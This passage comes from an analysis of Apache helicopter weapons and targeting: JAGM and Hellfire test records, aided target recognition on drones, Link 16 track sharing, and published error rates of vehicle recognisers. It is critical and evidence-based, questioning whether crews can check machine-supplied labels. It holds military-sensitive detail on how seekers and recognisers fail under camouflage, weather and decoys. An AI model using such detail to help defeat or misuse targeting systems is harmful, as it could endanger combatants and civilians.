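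The lower half of the table applies only if the vehicle keeps its speed and direction. If it stops right after the last fix, it will be about 300 metres from its predicted position after 30 seconds. Drivers stop for ordinary reasons, and soldiers who think a helicopter has seen them have a strong reason to stop or turn. Vehicles also bunch together on roads and at crossings, so the number near the target may be much higher than the average density suggests.

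The seeker may ignore parked vehicles in the circle if it is searching for a moving one, and may reject vehicles whose echo doesn't match the kind of target it is looking for. This filtering protects civilians only if the software can tell their vehicles from military ones.

### A missile with two seekers

The Joint Air-to-Ground Missile, or JAGM, is the successor to both kinds of Hellfire. Lockheed Martin builds it by fitting the body of the laser-guided Hellfire with a new guidance section that contains a laser seeker and a millimetre-wave radar seeker. *Joint Air Ground Missile JAGM*, a page from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, describes three modes. The laser gives precise guidance to a chosen point, the radar allows fire and forget, and a combined mode uses both.

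The missile did well in early tests, but the conditions were easy. By late September 2017, the Army had fired 20 of the missiles from an Apache in its main series of development tests. DOT&E's *JAGM* (fiscal year 2017) reports that 18 hit their intended targets, one struck the ground well away from its target, and one hit so low on the vehicle that investigators still had to decide whether to count it. The Army had chosen shots from the most favourable part of the missile's performance range, yet the Apache's sensors sometimes gave the missile a wrong target velocity without warning the gunner. Eighteen hits in 20 shots is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 70 to nearly 100 per cent.

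Later tests were harder. DOT&E's *JAGM* for 2018 records 49 test shots across a wider range of speeds, distances and targets. Smoke, dust, radar reflectors or camouflage netting obscured 13 of the armoured targets, and the missile still met its hit requirement. DOT&E's *JAGM* for 2019 reports that the Army also fired at several moving targets at once in realistic terrain, which is closer to the situation in which a seeker might choose the wrong vehicle. By 2020 the total had reached 87 shots. DOT&E's final assessment, *Joint Air-to-Ground Missile (JAGM)* (fiscal year 2022), found that the missile had exceeded its hit requirements on both the Apache and the US Marine Corps' AH-1Z helicopter. AH-1Z pilots missed one target in 15 engagements, which DOT&E attributed to problems with the aircraft and its awkward cockpit controls.

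This is a much stronger record than four live shots out of eight, but DOT&E's annual summaries omit the required hit rate and any separate count of missiles that struck the wrong vehicle. A high hit rate on a test range, where the testers have placed every vehicle, is weak evidence of how the seeker would behave on a busy road.

In the 2019 tests, crews with JAGM also destroyed targets that crews armed with the laser-guided Hellfire would frequently have bypassed for tactical reasons. Fire and forget let them attack air-defence vehicles with little exposure. A weapon that is safer for the crew is therefore likely to lead to more attacks as well as safer ones.

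### What can a person still call off?

JAGM restores some of the crew's control after launch, which the Longbow Hellfire had removed. DOT&E's *JAGM* (fiscal year 2020) describes a "regret avoidance" feature that lets the crew redirect a missile in flight, even when it is using its radar, to avoid hitting friendly troops or causing collateral damage. DOT&E doesn't explain how the feature works. The laser seeker is the obvious means, since a crew could divert the missile with a laser spot, as they can with the older Hellfire. If so, someone with a laser needs a view of the area, and a helicopter that has dropped behind a ridge would have to come up again or rely on another aircraft.

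The Spike NLOS (non-line-of-sight) missile, made by the Israeli company Rafael, can fly more than 25 kilometres. A camera in its nose sends pictures back by radio after launch, so the operator can watch the target area as the missile approaches and can still choose another target or steer the missile away. The helicopter can stay hidden throughout because the view comes from the missile.

| Weapon and mode | What the crew have chosen at launch | What they can change later | What they need to do so |
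|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided Hellfire | The object under the laser spot | The point of impact | A laser and a clear view |
| Longbow Hellfire, lock-on before launch | One object | Nothing | |
| Longbow Hellfire, lock-on after launch | A place and a type of target | Nothing | |
| JAGM, radar mode | An object or a place | The missile's course | Probably a laser with a view of the area |
| Spike NLOS | A place or an object | The target, or whether to attack at all | A radio link and an operator watching |

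Spike NLOS appears to combine the advantages of both, but it also has drawbacks. An enemy can jam its radio link, and fog or smoke can blind its camera when a radar would still work. It also needs an operator's attention until it hits, which fire and forget was meant to make unnecessary. One person can't closely watch 16 camera missiles arriving within a minute.

Being able to redirect a missile is useful only if somebody notices a reason to do it. Suppose a crew fire a JAGM from behind a ridge, in fog, at a radar symbol six kilometres away. They have about 30 seconds to turn the missile away. If a bus drives up beside the target during that time, they will not see it, and will know to act only if a scout or another aircraft sees it and radios them in time. Redirection would be far more useful on a clear day with the gunner's camera on the target, but the crew could then have used a laser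 from the start.

Longer range makes this more pressing. The War Zone's *How Lockheed Doubled The Range Of Its Joint Air-To-Ground Missile* describes a new version of JAGM with twice the range and a third seeker, which works in near-infrared light. Doubling the range roughly doubles the flight time, so the crew has longer to change their minds, but people on the ground also have longer to move.

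## What changes when image recognition, drones or a network supply the target?

A Longbow crew attack targets found by their own Apache or another in the team. But a target can also come from a drone's camera, or over a data network from a sensor the crew know nothing about, and image-recognition software may have labelled it before any person looked at it. This gives crews targets they could not have found themselves, but a label can reach the cockpit without the image it was based on.

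### Learning from pictures

A learned image recogniser is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn the pixels of a picture into scores. Engineers train it on thousands of pictures in which people have marked and named the vehicles. After each batch, the training program compares the recogniser's answers with the human labels and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the pictures are varied enough, the weights come to reflect features such as a tank's turret without anyone writing a rule for them. But the weights may reflect the sand instead if most of the tank pictures come from one desert range.

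The recogniser draws a box around part of the image and attaches a label and a confidence score. One common design computes a raw score for each class, raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 4 for a tank, 2 for an armoured personnel carrier and 1 for a lorry become confidence scores of 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

A score of 84 per cent can be read as the chance that the object is a tank only if engineers have checked the scores against real outcomes and the scene resembles the pictures they checked. The shares in this design also always add up to 100 per cent, so a combine harvester would be divided among tank, carrier and lorry unless the designers had added a class for everything else. Somebody also has to choose the score below which the screen shows nothing. Raising that threshold reduces the number of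 false targets, such as sheds, but hides more real tanks.

An image recogniser trained on the right pictures could tell a bridge-layer from a tank, which the Longbow radar, with its broad classes, may not do. A camera also records hull markings, which can help show which side a T-72 belongs to, although mud can cover them and an enemy can copy them. A radar echo can't show which side a tank belongs to, but radar works through thick fog and a camera doesn't.

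Engineers can also retrain a recogniser for new targets by adding pictures, without changing the camera. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the US Army's 4th Infantry Division, said his division did this in a week, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. It trained its software to label hulks, the old vehicles that soldiers shoot at on a firing range, as tanks. The label then generated a fire mission, the order to shoot at a target. This is a sensible way to rehearse with live ammunition, but it shows how much a label depends on its training pictures. That version of the software counted wrecks as tanks, and a crew in a real war would want to leave wrecks alone.

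### What the US Army has fielded and what it is testing

The Army calls this kind of software aided target recognition because it marks and labels likely targets for a person to judge. Its C5ISR Center, a research laboratory for sensors and communications, leads the work. ExecutiveGov, citing an Army statement, reports that by late 2026 the centre had tried the software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' comments to adapt it for drones. The centre and the Army's Aviation and Missile Center are preparing a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and are first combining the recogniser with software that lets several drones work as a team.

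The centre says it uses pictures from many environments to train the recogniser to find hidden and camouflaged targets. ExecutiveGov's account does not name the unit or give any results from the trial, so readers cannot use it to judge how well the software worked.

An earlier experiment is better documented. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes soldiers using small drones at Fort Irwin in California. A drone took off, flew to the area of interest, searched it and sent back the targets it detected, all without further human input. The detections appeared on a map application that soldiers already carry. The system was meant to spare soldiers hours of watching video. One squad leader called it a "game changer" and particularly liked the idea of choosing which target to nominate for attack.

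The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project* reports that the centre fielded aided target recognition software in Iraq and Afghanistan, mainly against explosive devices. Lafontaine, who writes for the centre, quotes its programme lead as saying that aided target recognition "has not yet been fielded", but the lead presumably meant on small drones. Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) describes the manufacturer BAE Systems' plans to try its own recogniser on armoured vehicles in two Army exercises.

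None of these announcements involves fitting a learned recogniser to an Apache. Apache crews currently use the radar, the sight in the nose, links to drones and, on newer aircraft, a network radio.

The nose sight's image-tracking software follows an object the gunner has already chosen but does not recognise it. DOT&E's *Lot 4 AH-64E Apache Attack Helicopter Follow-on Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2014) says that a new version of the software did at least as well as the old one in 622 uses during development tests at Yuma. When crews tried it in mock battles at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida the next year, it failed all 19 times to track a target accurately enough for them to fire, and they tracked their targets by hand. Matching the old version in development tests was evidently not enough, so a good result for the recogniser at Yuma would need the same kind of follow-up with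 crews.

### Using a drone's camera and laser

AH-64E crews can already receive video in the cockpit from the Gray Eagle, an armed Army drone, over a data link. DOT&E says they can also store the position of a target the drone has found, mark the target with the drone's laser, and steer the drone.

A drone overhead can show the gunner a vehicle that a ridge hides from the helicopter's nose sight, so the helicopter doesn't have to climb to see it. The crew can then launch a laser-guided missile from behind the ridge and guide it with the drone's laser. They can also steer the missile away from the target by moving that laser, as they could with the helicopter's own.

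The arrangement depends on the drone surviving and the data link working throughout the missile's flight. It also takes up much of the gunner's attention, because a gunner watching the drone's narrow picture is not watching the one from the helicopter.

### Drones launched from the helicopter

A launched effect is a small drone that a helicopter or a ground launcher releases. "Effect" is military shorthand for what the drone does, which can be reconnaissance, jamming or an attack. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers test launched effects prototypes* gives the goal of one 2024 exercise as "No humans at first contact". The drone would meet the enemy first, while the helicopter stayed further back.

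On 26 February 2026, an AH-64E launched an Altius 700, a medium-range drone made by the American company Anduril. Daniels (2026), in *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort*, calls the launch an experimental event. Daniels manages Apache modernisation for the Army, so he has reason to present the project well, but he makes a modest claim, that it went from a requirement to a launch in less than six months. He does not report that the drone recognised a target or that the crew attacked one it had found. The launch was part of a wider experiment at Yuma, which the U.S. Army dates to early March.

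Other helicopters and units are at a similar stage. In August 2025 an active-duty unit used short-range launched effects for the first time, in a demonstration before fielding (Schauer, 2025, *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground supports milestone user test of launched effects*). In June 2026 the crews of H-60M Black Hawk transport helicopters launched and controlled several medium-range drones (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk*).

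AeroVironment and Applied Intuition want to go further. They are offering the Army a launched effect called Mayhem 10, whose drones would work as a team to find, track and engage targets while one operator keeps "oversight of the group" (Inside Unmanned Systems' *AV, Applied Intuition Team to Bring Collaborative Autonomy to Mayhem 10* reports the companies' claims). "Oversight" could mean that the operator would approve each attack or only be able to stop one, and the difference matters a great deal.

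Anduril's Thunder is also a manufacturer's proposal. Shephard's *FIA 2026* (2026) reports that the company unveiled it at the Farnborough airshow in July 2026 as a "loyal wingman" for the Apache. Thunder is an uncrewed tiltrotor in the Pentagon's heaviest class of drone. Its rotors tilt forward so that it can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. Anduril presents it as an answer to the growing vulnerability of attack helicopters. That vulnerability is real, but the airshow launch does not show how well Thunder would recognise targets or what it would leave to the Apache's crew.

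### What Link 16 changed in 2014

Link 16 is a military data network that aircraft, ships and command posts use to share what they have found. Each object they find appears as a track, a record of its position that participants update as it moves. An AH-64E on the network receives other participants' tracks and automatically sends its own.

Mock battles at Eglin in August 2014 tested how much target tracks from the Link 16 network helped Apache crews. Teams of two aircraft flew 22 missions, 14 with the tracks and eight without, against soldiers with real vehicles, boats and simulated missiles. The clock stopped when a crew first pointed a sensor at a suspected target, so the test measured how quickly crews found something to look at.

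With Link 16, crews found small formations 18 minutes sooner on average. It made no difference with large formations, which were easy to find without it. The shorter summary in DOT&E's *AH-64E* gives the gain as seven minutes and does not explain the discrepancy. The two documents also define a large formation differently, one as starting at five vehicles and the other at ten, which may be part of the reason.

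The direction of the result is believable, but there are three reasons to doubt its size. First, the comparison for small formations rests on eight missions with Link 16 and only four without. Second, some of those missions were searches for a single enemy drone, which crews found in under two minutes with Link 16 and after 16 minutes without it, so part of the gain did not come from finding ground vehicles. Third, a laboratory generated the tracks from instruments on the target vehicles that reported their true coordinates, and DOT&E warns that these tracks were significantly more accurate than an airborne sensor could provide.

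To make up for this, the testers added false tracks, and crews often complained afterwards that these had confused them and wasted their time. The tracks were therefore either nearly perfectly placed or invented, while a real network would probably give crews many that are neither, such as a real vehicle 100 metres from where the map shows it.

Crews found the first target sooner with Link 16, but it had no measurable effect on mission success scores. They achieved complete or partial success in 16 of the 22 missions. The lack of effect is plausible because crews used their own sensors to find further targets after the first. But the Army designed the test around search times, and 22 missions could easily be too few to detect a modest effect on success.

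Data from the Link 16 network reduced the crew's workload when fewer than five targets were present, but with five or more it cluttered the display and increased the workload. The Apache's separate radar and laser warning systems had a worse problem, giving so many false alarms that crews ignored them and became complacent even about accurate warnings.

### One target, from the drone to the cockpit

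Suppose a small drone is flying 500 metres above a valley, and its recogniser labels an object three kilometres away as a tank with 84 per cent confidence. A soldier nominates the target, and the network passes it to an Apache behind a ridge. This example is invented, but Army experiments have tried most of its parts.

Information is first lost on the drone, where the camera recorded a whole scene but the recogniser outputs only a box, a label and a score. That output probably omits the 11 per cent score for an armoured personnel carrier, as well as the people standing beside the vehicle if nobody trained the software to mark people.

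Next, the drone has to turn the target's place in the picture into a place on the map, where a single dot doesn't show how uncertain the position is. If the camera's measured direction is wrong by half a degree, the position is off by about 26 metres to the side at three kilometres. If the drone finds the distance by following the camera's line down to flat ground, the same error would also put the target about 160 metres too near or too far, because the line meets the ground at a shallow angle. A laser rangefinder would cut the distance error to a few metres, but not every small drone has one.

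Then the soldier sends the target to the network. A person has looked at it, which is valuable, but the crew may not know whether that person studied the video for a minute or tapped the first symbol on the screen. Link 16 messages have fixed fields for data such as position, type and identity. The picture has to be sent separately, if at all, and the confidence score may well be dropped.

The most serious mistake could happen in the identity field. The recogniser's evidence supports only the classification "tank". If someone enters "hostile" because they expect only enemy tanks in the valley, the message carries an identification that the camera evidence does not support. In the cockpit, the crew see a hostile symbol at a definite point, and it looks the same whether a scout watched the tank fire or someone made a reasonable guess.

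Designers can avoid some of these losses. In EDGE 21, a 2021 Army experiment, a small drone detected a possible threat, and a Black Hawk with a long-range sensor went to identify it. The Black Hawk then sent both coordinates and an image to the network, according to the U.S. Army's *Army researching enhanced lethality for future aircraft*. This chain is better because a second sensor examined the object and the Black Hawk sent the image with the position. However, one official hoped attack crews could engage "almost simultaneously as the imagery becomes available", which would leave them little time to study it.

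A network can also change the target after a weapon is fired. The U.S. Army's *Smart sensor network helps redirect missile* describes an experiment at China Lake in which an operator aboard a Chinook transport helicopter fired a small glide weapon from a Gray Eagle drone. Ground sensors then found a higher-priority target nearby, and a second operator, in a command post, took control of the weapon and redirected it from the target the first operator had approved to the new one.

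### Can the crew check the label?

The crew can check a target supplied by software if they have a picture of it, but what they can check depends on the picture. The drone's own video lets the gunner see whether a vehicle labelled as a tank is really a combine harvester. That video comes from the same camera the software used, though, so smoke or a bad viewing angle that made the software misidentify the vehicle may mislead the gunner too. A separate sensor provides a stronger check because it doesn't rely on that camera.

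| Check | Errors it can expose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's video | A wrong label | Same camera, same viewpoint |
| The Apache's nose sight | A wrong label or position | The helicopter has to leave cover |
| A second drone | A wrong label or position | It may take minutes to arrive |
| Another track on the network | Possibly none | It may repeat the first report |

The last row is easy to overlook. If two independent sources are each wrong one time in five, both will be wrong only one time in 25. But if the second track is a copy of the first, both will still be wrong one time in five, and the crew will think they have confirmation. The crew need to know where each track came from to tell whether the second one confirms the first or just repeats it.

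A single image, however clear, is sometimes not enough to identify a target. In one of the 2014 missions, the enemy hid among people playing civilians, and an Apache crew followed an unmarked truck for more than 10 kilometres before a man got out and began to set up a mortar. The crew sent their video to the operations centre, received permission and fired the helicopter's gun. A perfect recogniser would have labelled the vehicle "truck" the whole way. The crew identified the man by his behaviour, which they saw only because they kept watching.

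The ground station lost the shared video when the helicopter flew too low for a clear line of sight to the station's antenna, so a crew hiding behind a ridge may be unable to show anyone else what they see.

The Army also wants drones to send crews fewer reports. Major General Cain Baker, who commands its aviation school, said in October 2026 that pilots had too many tablets, radios and data feeds. Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors* quotes him as wanting drones that share information and manoeuvre around threats "without having to go back to a cockpit on every single spot report". He compared these drones to the scout crews who once flew ahead of Apaches and did not call them constantly.

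He is right about the overload, as the cluttered displays of 2014 showed. But when the scouts didn't report a sighting, they had judged that it didn't matter, and an Apache pilot could ask them about it on the radio. If a drone's software drops a sighting because it has misclassified an ambulance as an army lorry, or a missile launcher as a farm vehicle, the crew won't know to ask about it.

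## How accurate is automatic recognition in tests?

Recognition software can miss a vehicle, report one that isn't there, count one vehicle as several, or misidentify a vehicle's type. Public test reports on the Longbow radar do not give a rate for any of these errors. The most detailed figures come from a customer, South Korea.

### The South Korean trials

South Korea bought 36 AH-64E Apaches under a 2013 deal, and six of them carry the radar. Defense News' *South Korea's Apache radars fail to recognize correct number of targets* (2018) gives the results of the radar's trials, which the country's arms procurement agency, DAPA, had reported to Lee Jong-myung, an opposition member of parliament.

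| Setting | Targets present | Targets the radar reported |
|---|---|---|
| Air assault test, October and November 2017 | 4 | 101 |
| Mountains, 6 km away | 18 | 9 |
| Mountains, 3 km away | 18 | 5 |
| Over water | Not given | 0 |

In the first trial, at least 97 of the 101 targets the radar reported were not among the four in the test. The radar may have picked up real vehicles, sheds or fences that were not part of the test, but this makes little difference to the crew. The ranked list has 16 places, so if the radar had filled it from those 101 reports, at least 12 places would have gone to something other than the four targets.

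The mountain results are odd because the radar did worse at the shorter distance. A vehicle returns an echo 16 times as strong at three kilometres as at six, so weak echoes can't explain the difference. The beam is also narrower at short range, so the software should be less likely to merge vehicles that stood close together. Perhaps the ridges hid more of the vehicles from the nearer position.

False alarms can also offset missed vehicles in a count. The nine targets reported at six kilometres could have been nine of the 18 vehicles, or four vehicles and five rocks. If each reported target was at most one vehicle, the radar found no more than half of the vehicles at six kilometres and no more than 28 per cent at three.

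Defense News does not give the number of scans, the types of vehicle or whether they were moving. Lee, as an opposition politician, had a motive to publicise a failure. But the figures came from the agency that bought the helicopters, and the agency had no obvious reason to make its own purchase look bad.

The zero over water is not comparable to the other results because the radar had no maritime mode at the time. The missing mode was still a serious gap for South Korea, which Lee said had bought the Apaches mainly to help stop North Korean speedboats and hovercraft from reaching its western islands.

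DAPA's spokesman, Kang Hwan-seok, said the U.S. Army had replied that it could upgrade the radar's software as part of its continuing work on the Apache, but that South Korea would need to add a "naval detection device", probably under a paid contract. Lockheed Martin declined to comment.

### Wrong velocities

In the 2017 tests of the JAGM missile, the gunner got no warning when the Apache gave the missile a wrong target velocity. According to DOT&E's *AH-64E Apache* (fiscal year 2017), both the nose sight and the fire-control radar produced such errors. The targeting systems also produced large errors in the target's location. DOT&E says only that the errors occurred "on occasion" and does not give their size.

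A wrong velocity could make the missile start its search in the wrong place, even if the crew had identified the right vehicle and had permission to attack it. Checking the target's label would not reveal this error.

DOT&E recommended that the Apache and missile programme offices find the source of the errors and remove or reduce them. In a February 2018 interview, Colonel David Warnick, who managed the missile project, said of the Apache office: "I think they've already identified a fix" (C4ISRNET, *Problems with Army's future air-to-ground missile fixed ahead of production decision*, 2018). This is weak evidence because he was describing another office's work and did not claim that anyone had tested the fix.

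Warnick also said the missile missed twice in its first 20 shots because the Army was testing "the edge of the envelope", the limits of what the missile could do. That is hard to reconcile with DOT&E's account that the Army had chosen easy shots, and DOT&E had less reason than Warnick to excuse the missile.

DOT&E's later annual summaries on the helicopter and the missile do not mention the velocity errors. Some indirect evidence suggests that the errors became rare or harmless. The missile later exceeded its hit requirement, and DOT&E reported in 2022 that the missile's real flights had matched the Army's predictions on thousands of points, including velocities and where the missile hit. But a seeker can sometimes find its target despite bad starting data, so a hit doesn't prove that the data were right. Retesting the sight and radar for these errors would give much better evidence.

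### The 2018 deficiencies and the 2019 test

The longer radar range and the maritime mode are part of Version 6, a large upgrade of the AH-64E's software and sensors. When the Army tested it in 2018, DOT&E recorded "multiple performance deficiencies" affecting the mission processor, the receiver that detects enemy radars, the fire-control radar, the nose sight and the link to drones. DOT&E does not describe the individual faults, so it is unclear whether they included wrong labels or false targets.

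The Army postponed the operational test until 2019 to deal with these problems, with DOT&E's support. By the end of fiscal year 2018 the programme office had identified fixes for most of them, and early retests suggested that some were gone. The Army ran more retests in 2019 to check the fixes. DOT&E then reported that most of the upgrades worked as expected in the operational test, except those for working with drones. That suggests the radar's main faults were gone, although DOT&E does not discuss each one.

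In the 2019 test, crews flew mock battles in Version 6 and the older Version 4, and also fired live weapons. The Version 6 crews had higher mission success scores and attacked from further away. According to ASDNews, the radar's makers said it detected "numerous ground and maritime targets" at the longer distances, and that missiles from the Apache then destroyed them. So the updated radar could find targets at sea, unlike the South Korean ones. The makers said the update needed no new hardware, so the "naval detection device" was apparently software.

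However, DOT&E's summary gives no count of false targets, missed vehicles or wrong labels. The better mission scores don't show how accurate the radar's recognition is, because Version 6 had many improvements besides the radar. Its crews found and attacked enemy radars at 4.5 times the rate of Version 4 crews, which DOT&E credits to the passive receiver and a better day camera. The camera also let crews positively identify targets from further away, though only in daylight. This is valuable because the radar now detects objects at twice the distance.

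South Korea decided in September 2022 to upgrade all 36 of its Apaches to Version 6 between 2023 and 2027, according to the Janes journalist Kadidal (2022). In May 2026 the US State Department approved a possible $1.2 billion package for them that includes Longbow radars (Army Recognition's *South Korea Upgrades AH-64E Apache Fleet With Longbow Radar and Drone Teaming*). Judging by these plans, the South Korean army presumably thinks the radar's problems are solved or solvable, but a published repeat of the 2017 trial with the new software would be far more informative.

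### Recognising vehicles in pictures

Researchers' published results on image recognition do not come from the U.S. Army's own software, but they show how much a good score depends on easy pictures.

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested recognisers on 18 types of military vehicle, with about 50 pictures of each. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. CLIP is a family of recognisers that learn from captioned internet pictures and can choose a label from a written list without further training. On clear pictures the largest version chose correctly 88.5 per cent of the time, and a smaller one 81 per cent.

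The researchers then covered parts of each picture in grey. The smaller version's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when broad vertical bars hid about 80 per cent of the picture, and by 60 points when simulated rain hid the same share. The bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, such as a wheel or part of the turret, while the rain breaks up every piece.

Extra training did not solve this. The researchers trained the final layer of another version on 16 pictures of each vehicle, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88 per cent. But their scores imply that its average accuracy across all densities of simulated snow rose only from about 30 to 32 per cent. An army that tested the two versions only in good weather would therefore greatly overestimate how much the training helps in snow.

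Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested the smaller version on 289 pictures of vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The test was lenient, because the researchers had already cropped the pictures to the vehicles and the classes were as broad as "military truck". Even so, the recogniser was right only 45 per cent of the time on the second video, compared with 81 per cent on the first and 88 per cent on the third. The researchers link the difference to the quality of the videos.

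Finding the vehicle in the first place is even harder. A consortium of European research institutes and arms companies tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage that none of the detectors could have trained on. The best reached an average precision of 29 per cent, according to *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026). Average precision combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of the boxes it draws that are right, over a range of confidence thresholds, so the result does not mean that 29 per cent of the boxes were right. For small objects seen from the air, no detector reached 10 per cent on a stricter version of the measure.

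Some of those errors would not matter to a crew. A box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a failure, even though the detector had found the tank. The detectors also had not been trained on military images, so the scores are closer to a starting point than to the best an army could achieve. However, their task was easy in one respect, because they only had to label objects "person" or "vehicle". The researchers point out that an operator would still have to judge the threat.

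*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of seven types of military vehicle under branches, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against more than one kind of sensor. In these mostly close-up pictures the vehicles remain easy to see, but the camouflage hides the details that distinguish similar types. From several kilometres away, a recogniser could easily miss a camouflaged vehicle altogether.

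Software that responds to the shape of a tank should label a good inflatable decoy as a tank, and a high confidence score would only mean that the decoy closely resembled one. Published error rates for decoys are much harder to find than those for rain or snow.

### What happens on new terrain

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained detectors on thermal images from three collections of drone footage and tested them on two others. Average precision was 50.8 per cent on the collection that looked more like the training images and 25.6 per cent on the other, which was filmed from 5 to 20 metres up rather than the 40 to 120 metres typical of the training footage.

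The researchers then used software to turn ordinary colour pictures from the new collections into artificial thermal images, and added these to the training data. This raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4 per cent. So an army can recover some of the loss if it has colour pictures of the place where it expects to fight. All the vehicles were civilian, and the detectors did not have to distinguish between types.

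The losses can be much larger with radar images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) studied synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received by a moving aircraft into a detailed image. The Longbow's makers do not describe their radar as working this way, so the results are only a rough guide to how it would perform.

Shaya trained a network to identify ten military vehicles in a standard set of radar pictures, and it was right 99 per cent of the time. He then blacked out a large square covering the vehicle in every picture and trained the network again. It still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, because it was recognising the ground around the vehicle.

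He next used a larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The network trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. On other pictures from those scenes it was right 96.8 per cent of the time, but in factory, urban and woodland scenes this fell to 22.8 per cent. Showing it only the vehicle raised the figure to 30.8 per cent, so the unfamiliar background had caused some of its errors. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced this set, also found that established methods performed poorly on new scenes and viewing angles.

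The viewing angle mattered nearly as much. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training pictures were 15 degrees away from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. The pictures were taken looking down at the vehicles at angles between 15 and 60 degrees. From an Apache 50 metres above level ground, the downward angle to a vehicle four kilometres away is less than one degree, so pictures taken from much steeper angles would be poor training for recognising vehicles from the helicopter.

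Shaya also tested what happens when the training library has gaps. The network was trained on pictures of 30 types from the test angle, but on pictures of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised those ten 9 per cent of the time and gave nearly 90 per cent of their pictures the name of one of the 30 familiar types. It recognised the familiar types 69 per cent of the time, so a user might trust it without noticing that it was misnaming the other ten. He suggests that software should pass a picture to a human analyst when the library has nothing from a similar angle. This rule is sensible and easy to apply, because the angle is known on board the aircraft.

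His study is a preprint that relies mainly on one network and limited training data, so the exact percentages may not apply to other systems. The sharp drop in performance on new scenes is better supported, because the dataset's creators reported scores between 12.9 and 33.6 per cent for comparable networks on the same test.

### When tanks are rare

A recogniser can be right about most objects and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. In an invented example, a sensor examines 100 objects, of which 20 are enemy tanks, and the software flags 90 per cent of the tanks and 10 per cent of everything else. It flags 18 tanks and eight other objects, so 18 of its 26 flags are right, or 69 per cent.

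Now suppose only five of the 100 objects are tanks. The same software would flag, on average, 4.5 tanks and 9.5 other objects.

| | 20 tanks in 100 objects | 5 tanks in 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks flagged | 18 | 4.5 |
| Other objects flagged | 8 | 9.5 |
| All flags | 26 | 14 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 32% |

If a share *p* of the objects are tanks, and the software flags a share *s* of the tanks and a share *f* of the other objects, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With five tanks, *f* would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent for 69 per cent of the flags to be correct again.

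Military vehicles usually make up a much larger share of the vehicles on a test range than on a road through a town. If the same software were used in the town, a larger share of the objects it flags as targets would therefore be false alarms, and these would most likely be civilian vehicles.

So far, every tank in the example has been an enemy. Suppose five of the 80 other objects are friendly tanks of the same model as the 20 enemy tanks. The software flags 90 per cent of these too, because they are tanks. On average, it now flags 30 objects: 18 enemy tanks, 4.5 friendly tanks and 7.5 other objects.

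A perfect classifier would flag all 25 tanks and nothing else. Of those tanks, 20 (80 per cent) would be enemy and five would be friendly. Even a classification score of 100 per cent does not measure whether the software can tell friend from foe.

### What the missing figures allow us to conclude

The Longbow's rate of wrong labels in combat is not public. The Pentagon keeps some test results secret, and DOT&E describes the full 2020 report on JAGM's first operational test as classified. A reliable combat rate may not exist even in secret. To calculate one, somebody would have to establish what every object on the radar's screen was, including those the crew ignored, and count the vehicles the radar missed.

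An army has a good reason to keep accuracy figures secret, since an enemy who knew which vehicles the radar mislabels could exploit that, so the lack of figures does not show that the radar is unreliable. The South Korean trials used older software and counted targets without checking their types, and Shaya's 22.8 per cent comes from civilian vehicles and a different kind of radar, so neither can replace the missing figures.

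DOT&E's favourable verdicts do not establish a low error rate either. They concern whether crews with the whole system can complete their missions, and a crew can do that by looking at the targets and discarding wrong labels. The radar may well classify targets automatically, as its makers claim, but there is no public figure for how often it classifies them correctly. Nobody outside the programme can therefore justify firing at an unseen target on the grounds that the radar's labels are usually right.

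A single published error rate would hold only for the terrain, viewing angles and mix of vehicles in the test that produced it. The real rate could be far higher in a town in another country. An army that wanted to rely on the radar's labels there would have to test it in similar conditions first, or have its crews look at each target before they fire.

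## How much of the decision is left to the crew?

The Longbow's list can hold 16 targets. A crew that spends 30 seconds checking a full list before firing has less than two seconds to look at each target. Two minutes allows 7.5 seconds each, which may be enough to recognise a tank in the open but probably not to find out whose it is.

The crew don't have to divide their time equally. They could spend ten seconds on each of the top three targets and ignore the other 13, or two crews could take eight targets each. But moving the camera also takes time. If the gunner needs two seconds to turn it to each symbol and focus (an assumed figure), 30 seconds isn't enough to point it at all 16. With two minutes, the gunner could look at each target for 5.5 seconds.

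### Accept, reorder, check or refuse

The crew have four basic choices for each target on the list.

| Choice | What the crew need | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | Permission to fire | Very little |
| Attack something else first | A reason to disagree with the order | They may not know the ranking rule |
| Check it through the camera sight | A clear view and several seconds | Ridges, fog and enemy air defences |
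| Refuse it | Doubt about the target | It may escape, or shoot at them |

Accepting the label takes the least effort and information, so a hurried crew will tend to accept it. Refusing it is physically just as easy, but a crew that sees only a symbol has no more evidence against the label than for it. Whether they fire then depends on their rules for cases of doubt.

A crew behind a ridge can study the symbols on the screen for as long as they like, but the vehicles may move in the meantime. If the crew scans again, they have a new list to review.

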